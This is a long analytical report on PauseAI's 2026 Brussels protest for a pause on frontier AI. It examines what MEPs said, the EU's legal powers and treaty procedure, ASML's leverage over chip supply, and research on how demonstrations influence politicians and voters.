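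The discussion also covered autonomous weapons and jobs. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, said a spokesperson for a leading AI company had told a recent workshop that the company would never again hire entry-level staff. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP, said the International Monetary Fund expected AI to replace 60% of roles in advanced economies. The fund had actually estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs there, and that roughly half of those might benefit.

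### Did any MEP endorse a pause?

The press release quotes four MEPs, all of whom took the risks seriously. In the remarks PauseAI chose to publish, none of them called for a pause.

Kolář told Fournes that he had the same worries and that something terrible might happen if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development. Regulating the pace could mean a pause or much milder rules. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian MEP and a vice-president of the Parliament, said that AI needed a global approach and that the EU could still influence how the world governs it. He supported international cooperation but did not say what governments should agree to.

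Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said that political momentum was gathering "towards a moratorium on AI development". But she was describing a trend, and she also proposed working with the heads of AI companies on a framework. Da Rui and Fournes go further and write that Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. If they are right, she is the only one of the four who endorsed the campaign's central demand. Their account is a paraphrase in a fundraising appeal, and it helps that appeal because PauseAI asks donors to fund its work to build the public support they say she asked for. It is still plausible, since politicians often tell campaigners that they agree but need more voters behind them.

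Benifei's view is especially important because he was one of the MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. He now chairs its delegation for relations with the United States, according to TU Wien DIGHUM's *Brando Benifei* (2026). At the conference he said loss of control was a real threat that lawmakers had to deal with. He also suggested extending the Act's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the law. PauseAI's organisers give different accounts of how far he would go.

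Da Rui and Fournes write that he suggested moving towards conditional restrictions on development once models passed certain capability thresholds. PauseAI UK reports only that he said the code could cover internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model within its own business. Restrictions on development would resemble the licensing system that PauseAI wants and could stop companies from training new models, which a rule on internal deployment would not do. He may have suggested both, but PauseAI's press release, published within days of the meeting, mentions neither.

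PauseAI claimed in its headline only that parliamentarians had acknowledged "catastrophic risks", which is a fair summary of the quotations. But the organisers selected those quotations, and there is no independent report to check them against. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led to press coverage but do not name an outlet, though they name several that covered the London march five days later.

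### The rally on Place du Luxembourg

The campaigners then moved outside to Place du Luxembourg, the square in front of the Parliament, where PauseAI had police authorisation for a one-hour rally from half past three. PauseAI planned speeches by some of the morning's speakers and a large black box to symbolise how little anyone understands about what happens inside frontier AI systems. Flyers were to be in English and French, and people could sign a statement calling for a global pause.

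PauseAI asked the EU to do three things:

- open negotiations for a global treaty to pause the development of frontier AI beyond the current state of the art, "conditional on demonstrable progress" in research on safety and alignment;
- establish strong international oversight before companies build larger systems, including monitoring of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and enforceable red lines;
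- champion democratic governance of AI, so that a handful of companies and governments do not make decisions that affect everyone.

The request for negotiations is the easiest to check, because the EU will either open them or not. But the wording doesn't make clear when the pause would end. PauseAI presumably meant that it should last until researchers had made demonstrable progress. Its full proposal sets a stricter condition, prohibiting training until people know how to build such systems safely. Researchers could demonstrate progress every year without meeting that condition.

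The oversight measures overlap with the treaty, which would need such monitoring. Requiring those measures before companies build anything larger would be a pause, at least until they were in place. The appeal for democratic governance is much vaguer, and the EU could claim that the AI Act, which an elected parliament approved, already meets it.

PauseAI was asking for much more than it had in 2023. Governments had held four AI summits since then, including one in India earlier that month, without agreeing on any binding limit. A treaty was the obvious next demand, but the Parliament could not grant it because the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has to authorise treaty negotiations. MEPs who agreed with the protesters could only urge others to act.

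### How large was the protest?

PauseAI put the crowd at around 100 but didn't explain who had counted. That would be about twenty times the turnout in 2023, if there really were five protesters at Microsoft. As in London the previous June, the turnout is a poor guide to local support. Around eighty people had just attended the training, and if most of them stayed for the rally, perhaps only twenty or thirty others joined them. PauseAI also had no Belgian branch at the time, though people who had been at the conference founded one within weeks.

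Brussels regularly has far larger protests. In March 2026, demonstrators marched against the Belgian government's cuts to pensions and unemployment benefits. Euronews reported that the police estimated the crowd at about 80,000, while trade unions claimed more than 100,000. Even the police figure is 800 times PauseAI's. In January 2022, more than 50,000 people marched in Brussels against Covid restrictions.

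Those marches concerned policies that directly affected people's incomes or daily lives, and the unions already had large memberships. A campaign with a narrower request to the EU is a better comparison. Kaye's *Animal rights activists stage second day of protests at European Commission* reported that more than 100 activists had gathered outside the Commission's headquarters to complain about industry's influence on animal welfare policy. Organisers expected a similar number outside its health directorate the next day. PauseAI's turnout was respectable by that standard, but the animal rights campaign expected to match it two days in a row.

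The conference also led to further work. PauseAI UK reports that several participants have since met their own MEPs. Others started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over the risks of AI, and the German branch gained a full-time organiser.

Opposition to AI in Brussels went beyond superintelligence. Extinction Rebellion's *People's Summit on Dataclouds and Energy* announced that campaigners planned to gather on 25 March outside a data-centre industry conference they could not afford to attend. They wanted to discuss how much AI people need, who should own it and how new data centres would affect the cost of water and electricity.

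## Why press the EU, and could it negotiate a pause?

Nearly all the companies at the frontier of AI are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and Britain has left the EU. So it is not obvious why anyone who wants these companies to stop should protest in Brussels.

According to PauseAI, Fournes gave MEPs three arguments in February 2026: that EU privacy law had changed how companies handle data around the world, that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite American resistance, and that the production of advanced chips depends on European machines. Supporters can add that the EU already regulates frontier models through the AI Act. Each argument has some truth, but together they make a better case for regulation than for a pause.

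### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. PauseAI's licensing plan starts at the same threshold, but the Act only adds duties for the developer. It must notify the Commission, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

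Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in September 2026 that EU law already requires companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and limit the risk of losing control of a model. She added that no such rule applied worldwide, according to the Greek news site Reporter, citing Politico.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

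The Commission could use these powers to take a model off sale in 27 countries, but not to stop a company from training one in Texas. The Act covers models that companies put on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. The Commission would have no power over a company that used a new model only to build the next one and sold neither in Europe, or over a system built solely for military use. If models began improving themselves before anyone released them, a power over sales would come too late. Benifei's idea of covering internal deployment in the Act's code of practice would narrow the gap, but signing the code is voluntary.

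Enforcement also takes computing power. On 1 December Dimitris Papastergiou, Greece's minister for digital governance and AI, proposed that the AI Office use the EU's "AI factories", which offer access to supercomputers. Newsit, another Greek news site, reported that he wanted the office to check safeguards independently instead of relying on companies' assurances. His proposal suggests that the office cannot yet run such checks on the scale it needs.

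### Would EU rules spread?

Fournes's example of a rule that spread was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Companies outside Europe changed their practices, including Microsoft, which extended the law's main rights to its customers everywhere. Brazil passed a similar law within months. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. It tends to happen when a company wants to keep selling to Europe's 450 million people and finds it cheaper to run one version of its product than two.

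Safety testing fits that pattern well. A developer that has tested a model for the Commission has the results for every other country too, and would save little by selling a less thoroughly tested version elsewhere. A pause does not fit the pattern, because a company that obeyed it would lose its next product in every market, while a company that defied it would lose only its European sales. A company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions would probably give up the European market. Companies have withheld products over much smaller matters. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the EU, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable.

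The Commission has also become less keen on making rules. The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act, and the Commission has withdrawn a planned directive on liability for harm from AI. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026), Soares reported that MEPs called for the directive's revival, but the Commission defended the withdrawal around the time of a parliamentary debate on 22 October.

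### The lesson of the Paris agreement

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country pledged to limit its greenhouse gas emissions. Fournes concluded from the agreement that when enough countries build a credible framework, even reluctant powers cannot ignore it indefinitely.

But the United States helped build the Paris agreement. Barack Obama's government announced emission targets jointly with China a year before the conference, and negotiators left national targets non-binding partly because the US Senate would not have ratified binding ones. The significant US resistance came after the agreement was made, when Donald Trump twice withdrew the country. The agreement has survived both withdrawals.

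The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, is closer to what Fournes described. The United States refused to ratify it, but the EU saved it from collapse and it took effect in 2005. Global emissions kept rising, partly because neither the United States nor China had to cut theirs.

A climate treaty is still useful when a large polluter stays out, because every tonne of carbon the others don't emit reduces warming. A pause has no such partial benefit if the country with the strongest AI companies keeps developing AI. Superintelligence would arrive almost as soon as it would have anyway, and the countries that had stopped would have less influence over it.

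Fournes's answer was that American administrations change and "the framework must be ready when they do". The next president takes office in January 2029. Fournes cited an estimate that AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2031, so a framework that depended on a new president could easily be too late. Preparing one still makes sense, since a serious accident might change minds in Washington sooner, and negotiators would save months if they had already agreed on definitions and inspection rules.

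### ASML and the supply of chips

A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ordinary lenses absorb, so the machine steers it with exceptionally smooth mirrors, made in Germany by Carl Zeiss. *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. ASML's customers include TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips used to train frontier AI.

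This gives Europe leverage, as Fournes argued, but the Dutch government holds most of it. Companies need a licence to export anything on the EU's common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and national authorities decide on each application. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and it restricts some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines too, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Premier Hopes to Prevent More US Export Curbs on ASML* (2026). EU governments could ban exports together through sanctions, as they have with Russia, but sanctions need unanimity, so the Netherlands could veto them.

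So far the Dutch have restricted exports to China, after years of American pressure. To force a pause, they would have to threaten the chipmakers that supply American companies, and a current dispute suggests they would be reluctant. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV sales to China. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), Washington would otherwise enforce the restrictions itself, through a rule that covers foreign products made with American technology. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

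A government that fights this hard for sales to one country is unlikely to volunteer to end sales to the others. ASML is Europe's most valuable company. Its finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing its machines in China would alone reduce revenue by 14–15%, IO+ reported. China might also retaliate against European industry.

The Dutch position leaves room for a treaty. The government objects to an American ultimatum and says that export controls work best when countries cooperate voluntarily, as they would under a pause treaty. But in June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to coordinate the supply of chips and AI, as Gore-Langton reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). Pressing for a treaty would mean using its leverage against the country that leads the alliance.

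Even a complete halt to exports would work slowly, because data centres and factories would keep the chips and machines they already have. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Withdrawing maintenance would work faster, because without ASML's engineers the proportion of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Either measure could slow the growth of computing power over several years, but neither would stop a training run already under way.

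ASML may be more useful for verifying a pause than for forcing one. The company knows where it has delivered its EUV machines, and only a few chipmakers own any. Its delivery records would give inspectors a starting point for the chip tracking that PauseAI proposes. The EU could offer that help if the United States and China already wanted a treaty.

### Would governments want it?

The United States does not want such a treaty now. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told the AI summit in India in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to PauseAI. In September, Trump called warnings about AI safety a hoax and argued that slowing down would give China the lead, according to Reporter. But The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed creating a channel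 for concerns about AI that same month. If the two countries agreed on a pause, they would not need the EU's permission. The marchers who appealed to Trump and Xi in November 2026 were therefore addressing the people with the most power to grant their demand. The EU could still draft terms and bring in other countries.

Many European leaders would rather join the AI race than stop it. An EU envoy gave the warning in the title of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the Commission is mobilising about €30bn for seven "AI gigafactories" and estimates that technological sovereignty will need at least €500bn of investment. According to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also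 wants to pace frontier models, so the Commission is asking the leaders in AI to slow down while it spends money to catch up with them.

Campaigners could argue that a pause would suit Europe because it would stop the leading companies from pulling further ahead. That argument works only if European companies may keep training until they catch up, and PauseAI's threshold would stop them too.

Governments that want an agreement could also negotiate one elsewhere. Soares reported that Jozef Síkela, the EU's commissioner for international partnerships, pointed to the G7, the G20, the UN and several other existing forums in the October debate. The UN's secretary-general has asked countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

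European countries have already acted without the EU. Nine countries, including France, Finland and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on 9 November 2026. No EU institution signed it, and neither did the United States or China. The declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training. These mechanisms would let a company pause but would not commit it to doing so.

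### How the EU makes a treaty

Three institutions have confusingly similar names. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. The European Council brings together their presidents and prime ministers, who set the EU's general direction. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, based in Strasbourg and separate from the EU.

Article 218 of the *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union* gives most of the power over treaties to the Council of the EU. A pause treaty would normally go through six steps:

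1. The Commission recommends that the EU open negotiations.
2. The Council decides whether to authorise them. If it agrees, it names a negotiator, usually the Commission, and can issue instructions. This is the negotiating mandate.
3. The Commission negotiates with other countries, while a committee of national officials may follow the talks.
4. The Council authorises signature. Signing does not yet bind the EU permanently, but the Council can apply a treaty provisionally from this point.
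5. The Parliament gives or refuses its consent.
6. The Council concludes the treaty, which then binds the EU's institutions and its member states.

The first step is a routine document. On 28 July 2026, for example, the Commission asked the Council for authority to join UN talks on protecting people in disasters, in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2026). An AI treaty had not reached that stage by the end of the year. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister was still urging the EU to initiate an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relayed Politico's reporting.

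The Council mostly decides on treaties by qualified majority, according to its guide *international agreements*. That usually means at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Some subjects, including foreign and security policy, need unanimity. The Parliament has no say over agreements that concern only that policy, according to EU Monitor's *Agreement procedure (ACC)*. Campaigners who compare a pause to nuclear arms control may therefore be choosing the harder route, because any one government could block the mandate if the pause were treated as security policy. Presenting it as regulation of commercial AI would probably avoid that veto.

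The AI Act helps give the EU authority to negotiate a pause, because the EU can make treaties that affect rules it has already adopted. But the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. A pause that exempted military laboratories would be easy to evade, so the 27 member states would probably have to join the treaty alongside the EU. Each would then follow its own approval procedure. The EU and its members signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and several national parliaments had still not approved it nine years later.

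### What a protest outside the Parliament can achieve

The European Parliament has a right to full information at every stage of the negotiations, according to the Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship*. It can also question commissioners, ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned treaty is lawful, and pass non-binding resolutions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reported that the Parliament passed one in November 2026 calling for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. MEPs cannot write the negotiating mandate or amend the negotiated text.

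MEPs' greatest power over treaties is to refuse consent, and protesters have persuaded them to use it. In early 2012 tens of thousands of people marched in European cities against ACTA, a treaty on counterfeiting and online piracy that the EU had already signed. That July the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, and it never took effect in Europe. The pause campaign, however, needs a new treaty, and MEPs cannot start one that governments do not want.

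A rally on Place du Luxembourg therefore does not put pressure on the Council, although its headquarters are only about a kilometre away. Moving the rally there would not help much, because ministers come to Brussels for meetings and answer to governments at home. Campaigners would do better to press ministers in their own capitals. Large countries carry the most weight in a qualified majority vote, and Germany's digital minister told his colleagues on 1 December that Europe needed to catch up in advanced AI, according to UA.News. France's digital minister wanted Europe to play an important part in shaping safety rules, which might make Paris more promising than Berlin.

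National leaders can also push the Commission to take the first step. They held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin, where Geoffrey Hinton spoke, and they plan to discuss it again on 5 February 2027, The Brussels Times reported.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU has already taken the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence most of the way through this procedure. The convention is the first legally binding international agreement on AI, according to CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026). Its progress gives a rough idea of how long a pause treaty might take.

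| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The Council of Europe's drafting committee met for the first time |
| August 2022 | The Commission recommended that the EU take part |
| 21 November 2022 | The Council of the EU gave the Commission a mandate |
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopted the text |
| 5 September 2024 | The Commission signed for the EU, with the Council's authorisation |
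| June 2025 | The Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention |
| 11 March 2026 | The Parliament gave its consent |

The talks lasted about two years. Parliament gave its consent 18 months after signature, and the Council still had to conclude the convention. The process took three years and seven months from the Commission's recommendation to the vote. If the Commission recommended a pause treaty in January 2027 and everything moved at the same speed, MEPs would vote in August 2030, close to the end of the range that Fournes cited for AGI.

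The Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. No member of the centre-right, socialist, liberal or Green groups voted against it. The opposition came mainly from the hard right, according to HowTheyVote.eu's page on the vote, while 63 of the 77 European Conservatives and Reformists who voted abstained. Only seven of 19 Czech MEPs voted in favour. A pause would probably divide this majority, since many of its members also want Europe to build frontier models.

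The convention was also much easier to support than a pause treaty would be. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the European Parliament's summary emphasises protecting children from manipulative chatbots. The EU expects to meet the convention's obligations largely through the AI Act, so joining requires little new law, whereas a pause treaty would require the EU to forbid work that is now legal.

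The convention leaves out most of what a pause would cover. It generally exempts research on systems that nobody can use yet, which would include most training of new frontier models. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. They must apply it to public authorities but can choose how to deal with private companies. Negotiators made that concession partly to keep the United States involved, and the Biden administration signed it in September 2024. Governments report on what they have done, but no inspectors visit data centres.

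The convention requires each country to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on particular uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could prohibit a form of facial recognition on that basis, for example, but it would have no duty to limit the power of the model behind it.

The EU can ratify a treaty much faster when its governments are determined. Countries adopted the Paris agreement in December 2015. MEPs approved it on 4 October 2016 and the EU ratified it the next day, less than ten months after its adoption. But negotiations had begun in 2011, and the United States and China had joined before MEPs voted.

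## How can a demonstration change the minds of politicians and voters?

A peaceful demonstration can affect policy only by changing how other people act, which can happen in four ways. Politicians may treat the crowd as a sign of what voters care about. Journalists may cover the protest and bring the issue to people who had never thought about it. Members of the public may come to agree with the protesters. Some of those who attend may go on to other activism, such as lobbying or running a local group. A big march may have all four effects at once, so researchers struggle to tell which one mattered.

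### What politicians learn from a crowd

An opinion poll measures how many people hold a view, but not how many would give up a Saturday for it. A protest gives politicians some evidence of that. For the protest to work, politicians must hear about it, believe that the crowd represents voters they need, have the power to act, and draw the conclusion that the protesters intended. A minister who learns that voters are worried about AI might support a pause, but might instead promise them a European AI industry that they can trust.

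Charles Tilly, an American sociologist who studied the history of protest, argued that people in power respond to four qualities in a crowd. Worthiness means the protesters behave like respectable citizens. Unity means they agree on what they want. Numbers means how many there are, and commitment means they will put up with some hardship and keep coming back.

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave tested Tilly's idea on 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. Nearly two-thirds of those approached took part, a very high rate for such busy people. In spring 2015, interviewers visited the politicians in their offices and showed each one two television news reports, each about a minute long, of a march in Brussels for clearer and more humane asylum rules. The politicians knew the reports were fictional, but they looked real and carried the public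 broadcaster's logo. The researchers had made 32 versions with different footage and commentary. After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it and whether they would act on it.

The table shows how many points each quality added on average.

| Quality | Weak version | Strong version | Importance of the issue | Agreement | Intention to act |
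|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, arrests | Calm march | No clear effect | 0.38 | No clear effect |
| Unity | Mixed demands, including peace in Syria | One demand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | Over 5,000, more than expected | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in a row, with another planned | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

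Numbers and unity influenced the politicians on all three measures, by similar amounts. Worthiness made them more sympathetic but no more likely to act. Commitment had little effect, although politicians were somewhat more willing to mention a persistent campaign to colleagues.

These effects are small. A march that was strong on all four qualities scored 6.4 for agreement, against 5.3 for one that was weak on all four. The politicians' existing views made far more difference. The model predicted agreement of 2.4 for the most hostile politician and 8.6 for the most sympathetic. But asylum was already a bitterly contested subject in Belgium, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protesters to have more influence on newer issues. That is encouraging for the pause campaign, since few politicians have long defended a position on superintelligence.

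The experiment can't separate the effect of a large crowd from the effect of surprise, because the reports of large marches also described turnout as higher than expected. The politicians answered straight after watching the reports, and nobody checked whether they later took any action.

Wouters and Walgrave also varied who was marching, showing either asylum seekers alone or asylum seekers with Belgian supporters from many associations. This made no significant difference, so a broad coalition is neither a strength nor a weakness in itself. The result for unity shows that a varied message is a weakness, even when nobody objects to the extra demand, as with peace in Syria. The protesters at Anthropic's stock market listing made that mistake. The July march in San Francisco is harder to judge, because its marchers shared a demand but not their reasons, whereas the disunited marchers in the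 experiment shared neither.

### Getting into the news, and how

Most politicians and voters never see a protest in person, so its effect depends on how journalists cover it. Editors must think it newsworthy, and reporters must explain the demand instead of just describing the protesters' costumes, and present the protesters as people with a reasonable complaint. Even then, the public may lose interest before any politician has had time to respond.

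Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied how protests by black Americans influenced politicians and voters between 1960 and 1972. To get television coverage, civil rights leaders often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because there were television stations nearby in Montgomery. Wasow compared the timing of protests with about 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, as well as speeches in Congress and opinion polls.

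Nonviolent protests led to more news about civil rights, especially when police or white vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, news coverage shifted to riots and the need for order, and so did the attention of politicians and the public. According to Wasow's theory, if both sides are violent, the press will usually adopt the majority's point of view.

Public attention to an issue can rise quickly. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, had turned dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, 48% did. The figure then fell almost as fast as it had risen. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year, but it already had a bill before it. No parliament has a pause treaty before it, so a similar burst of attention might fade before legislators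 had anything to vote on.

A calm protest may get no attention. Wasow quotes a reporter who found a peaceful picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, "a dull story" even though it was the first of its kind. The pause campaign has the same difficulty, because when the police close the streets for a march and everyone goes home afterwards, the protesters look worthy but there is little to film.

### Do protests persuade the public?

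For a protest to persuade people, they have to hear its argument, believe it and care enough to let it affect how they vote. Several researchers have used rain to measure protests' effect on votes, because rain changes the size of a protest but has nothing to do with local opinion. They cannot just check whether places with large protests vote differently, because people hold large protests where many residents already agree with them.

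Imagine 100 counties with 100,000 residents each, similar politics and the same chance of rain on the day of a national protest. It rains in half of them. On average 200 people protest in each dry county and 100 in each wet one. At the next election, the party that the protesters favour wins an average of 15,600 votes in the dry counties and 15,000 in the wet ones. Since only luck decided which counties got wet, the protests probably caused the difference. The effect of each extra protester is the difference in votes divided by the difference in turnout:

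(15,600 − 15,000) ÷ (200 − 100) = 6 votes

Economists call rain an instrumental variable when they use it like this. The calculation assumes that rain affected votes only by keeping protesters at home. If rain also spoiled the mood of those who came, or kept camera crews away, six votes is too high an estimate for the effect of one more protester. The 600 votes would still be an effect of a dry day for the protest.

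*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. The study compared 588 counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that got less, adjusting for population, past elections and how often it usually rained there in April.

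Rain roughly halved attendance, reducing it by 0.082% of the population. In the congressional elections of November 2010, the Republican vote was larger in the dry counties by 1.04% of the population. Dividing the second figure by the first gives between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester. In a survey shortly before the election, strong support for the Tea Party averaged 12% and was about six percentage points higher in dry districts. Representatives from dry districts also moved a little to the right in Congress, casting about one more conservative vote in 2010 out of the 24 that a lobby group scored.

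To see whether chance could explain these results, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rainfall on 627 earlier April days, which could not have affected the rallies. About 9% of those days produced an apparent effect on Republican votes at least as large as the real one. When the researchers combined all their outcomes, only 2.9% of the days produced an effect that large. So the rallies very probably helped the movement, but the estimate of 12 votes is much less certain.

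Wasow used differences in rainfall to study the effect of the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimates that violent protests shifted the white vote towards the Republicans by between 1.5% and 7.9%, which was probably enough to make Richard Nixon president. He also found that the Democrats' share of the vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. This second result is less certain because it comes from comparing counties over time, without using rainfall to separate the effect of the protests from other changes.

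Neither case closely resembles the campaign against frontier AI. Ryan Enos, a political scientist, told Blei that racial attitudes and politics were very different in the 1960s and that the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones. The Tea Party's supporters could express their new opinions by voting Republican, but in most countries no large party proposes a pause.

Both movements were also unusually large and well known, so they probably make protest look more effective than it usually is. Researchers have less reason to study rallies that had no effect.

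### Recruiting people who do other work

A protest can also matter because of its effect on the people who attend. For this to work, newcomers have to turn up, meet the organisers and return to do something useful. It fails if the crowd consists of existing activists, or if nobody contacts the newcomers afterwards.

The Tea Party is the best evidence for this route. By July 2010, counties that had stayed dry during the 2009 rallies had more local organisers per person than rainy ones, and the difference was about 13% of the average across all counties. The rain in 2009 also affected attendance at the 2010 rallies. Madestam and colleagues estimate that every 11 or so extra protesters in 2009 produced one extra organiser. They counted organisers by their profiles on Tea Party websites, which don't show how much work each organiser did.

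Madestam and colleagues think that these local networks explain the later votes better than signalling does. The effect of the rain did not fade over the following months. If it had come from politicians taking a small, wet rally as evidence that few voters cared, it should have faded as they found out the truth. Publicity does not explain much either. Local newspapers in wet areas printed about one fewer article a week on the Tea Party at the time of the rallies, but after that the gap reappeared only around a few important dates. Many local groups, meanwhile, began with people who had first met at a rally.

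When no government is ready to grant a movement's demand, recruiting activists has an advantage over making headlines, which are old within days. An activist who joined in 2026 can still visit a minister in 2028.

### Why 3.5% is not a target for a treaty

Many activists believe that a nonviolent movement is certain to win once 3.5% of the population takes part. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) helped to popularise the claim, with examples such as the crowds that brought down Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia in 2003. Extinction Rebellion adopted the figure for its climate campaign. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* offers a sympathetic critique of that decision.

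The 3.5% figure comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. As Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) points out, they studied "maximalist" campaigns, which tried to replace a regime. They noticed that the nonviolent ones had succeeded whenever more than 3.5% of the population joined in sustained action.

Chenoweth (2024) has since called the 3.5% rule "a tendency, rather than a law" in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. More than 6% of Bahrain's population joined the movement that began there in 2011, and it still failed. Most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Reaching the threshold is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success, even for the campaigns the rule describes.

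The crowd itself may not be what makes a movement succeed. In a passage reproduced on the Commons Library site, Chenoweth says that mass participation is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much wider public support beneath it. People also tend to join a movement when it looks likely to win. If 3.5% of a country is on the streets, the government may already be close to falling, and a campaign that assembled the same crowd without that wider support might achieve much less.

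The bigger problem for the pause campaign is that overthrowing a government and obtaining a treaty are different tasks. A ruler needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to come to work. If enough of them refuse, he falls and the movement has won. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, an interview with Krugman, Chenoweth distinguished the question of whether protests matter from whether civil resistance does. Civil resistance includes strikes, boycotts and refusing to obey, which can make a country impossible to govern. A treaty requires governments to do something new, agree on the details with their rivals and enforce the agreement for years, and refusing to cooperate with a government cannot make it negotiate well.

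It is also unclear which population the 3.5% should refer to. In the EU, 3.5% is nearly 16 million people, but few of the companies they want to stop are there. In the United States, the figure is about 11 million, according to Politics Outdoors. The "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump on 14 June 2025, among the largest in American history, drew between 2 million and 4.8 million people, according to estimates reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2025). A treaty would also need China, where 3.5% is almost 50 million people and the police would not let them assemble.

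### What can 100 people do?

The rally in Brussels in February 2026 had about 100 people, a fifth the size of the march that Wouters and Walgrave used as their example of a disappointing turnout. It was very weak evidence of what voters want. Most of the crowd had probably come to Brussels for the training conference, which drew people from fifteen countries, so few could have voted for any particular MEP. Politicians in Brussels are also used to protests. Police recorded at least 446 about asylum and migration alone between 2001 and 2010, or nearly one a week.

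Small groups can at least control their unity and worthiness. The Brussels protesters were peaceful, and a request to open treaty negotiations is clear enough for an MEP to repeat. In the experiment, unity mattered about as much as whether 500 or 5,000 people marched. But that result is an average over marches of those two sizes, and it may not hold for a much smaller crowd. Holding the same rally every month would show commitment, but that quality had the weakest effect in the experiment.

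Small protests can still lead to meetings with politicians. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely if politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or promote the issue within their own parties. By that standard the campaigners did quite well in Brussels, where eight MEPs came to hear them, but this was at the conference that morning, before the rally started. A rally could help such MEPs later if it gave them something to show their colleagues, though a photograph of 100 people might convince those colleagues that the issue could wait.

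A protest this small can get press coverage if something other than its turnout interests reporters. Politico covered the tiny protest outside Microsoft in 2023, probably because a group that wanted to stop AI was a novelty, but the small turnout became part of the story. By 2026 such groups were no longer a novelty. A well-known speaker such as Stuart Russell, or a link to that week's news, would probably attract more reporters than another fifty marchers would.

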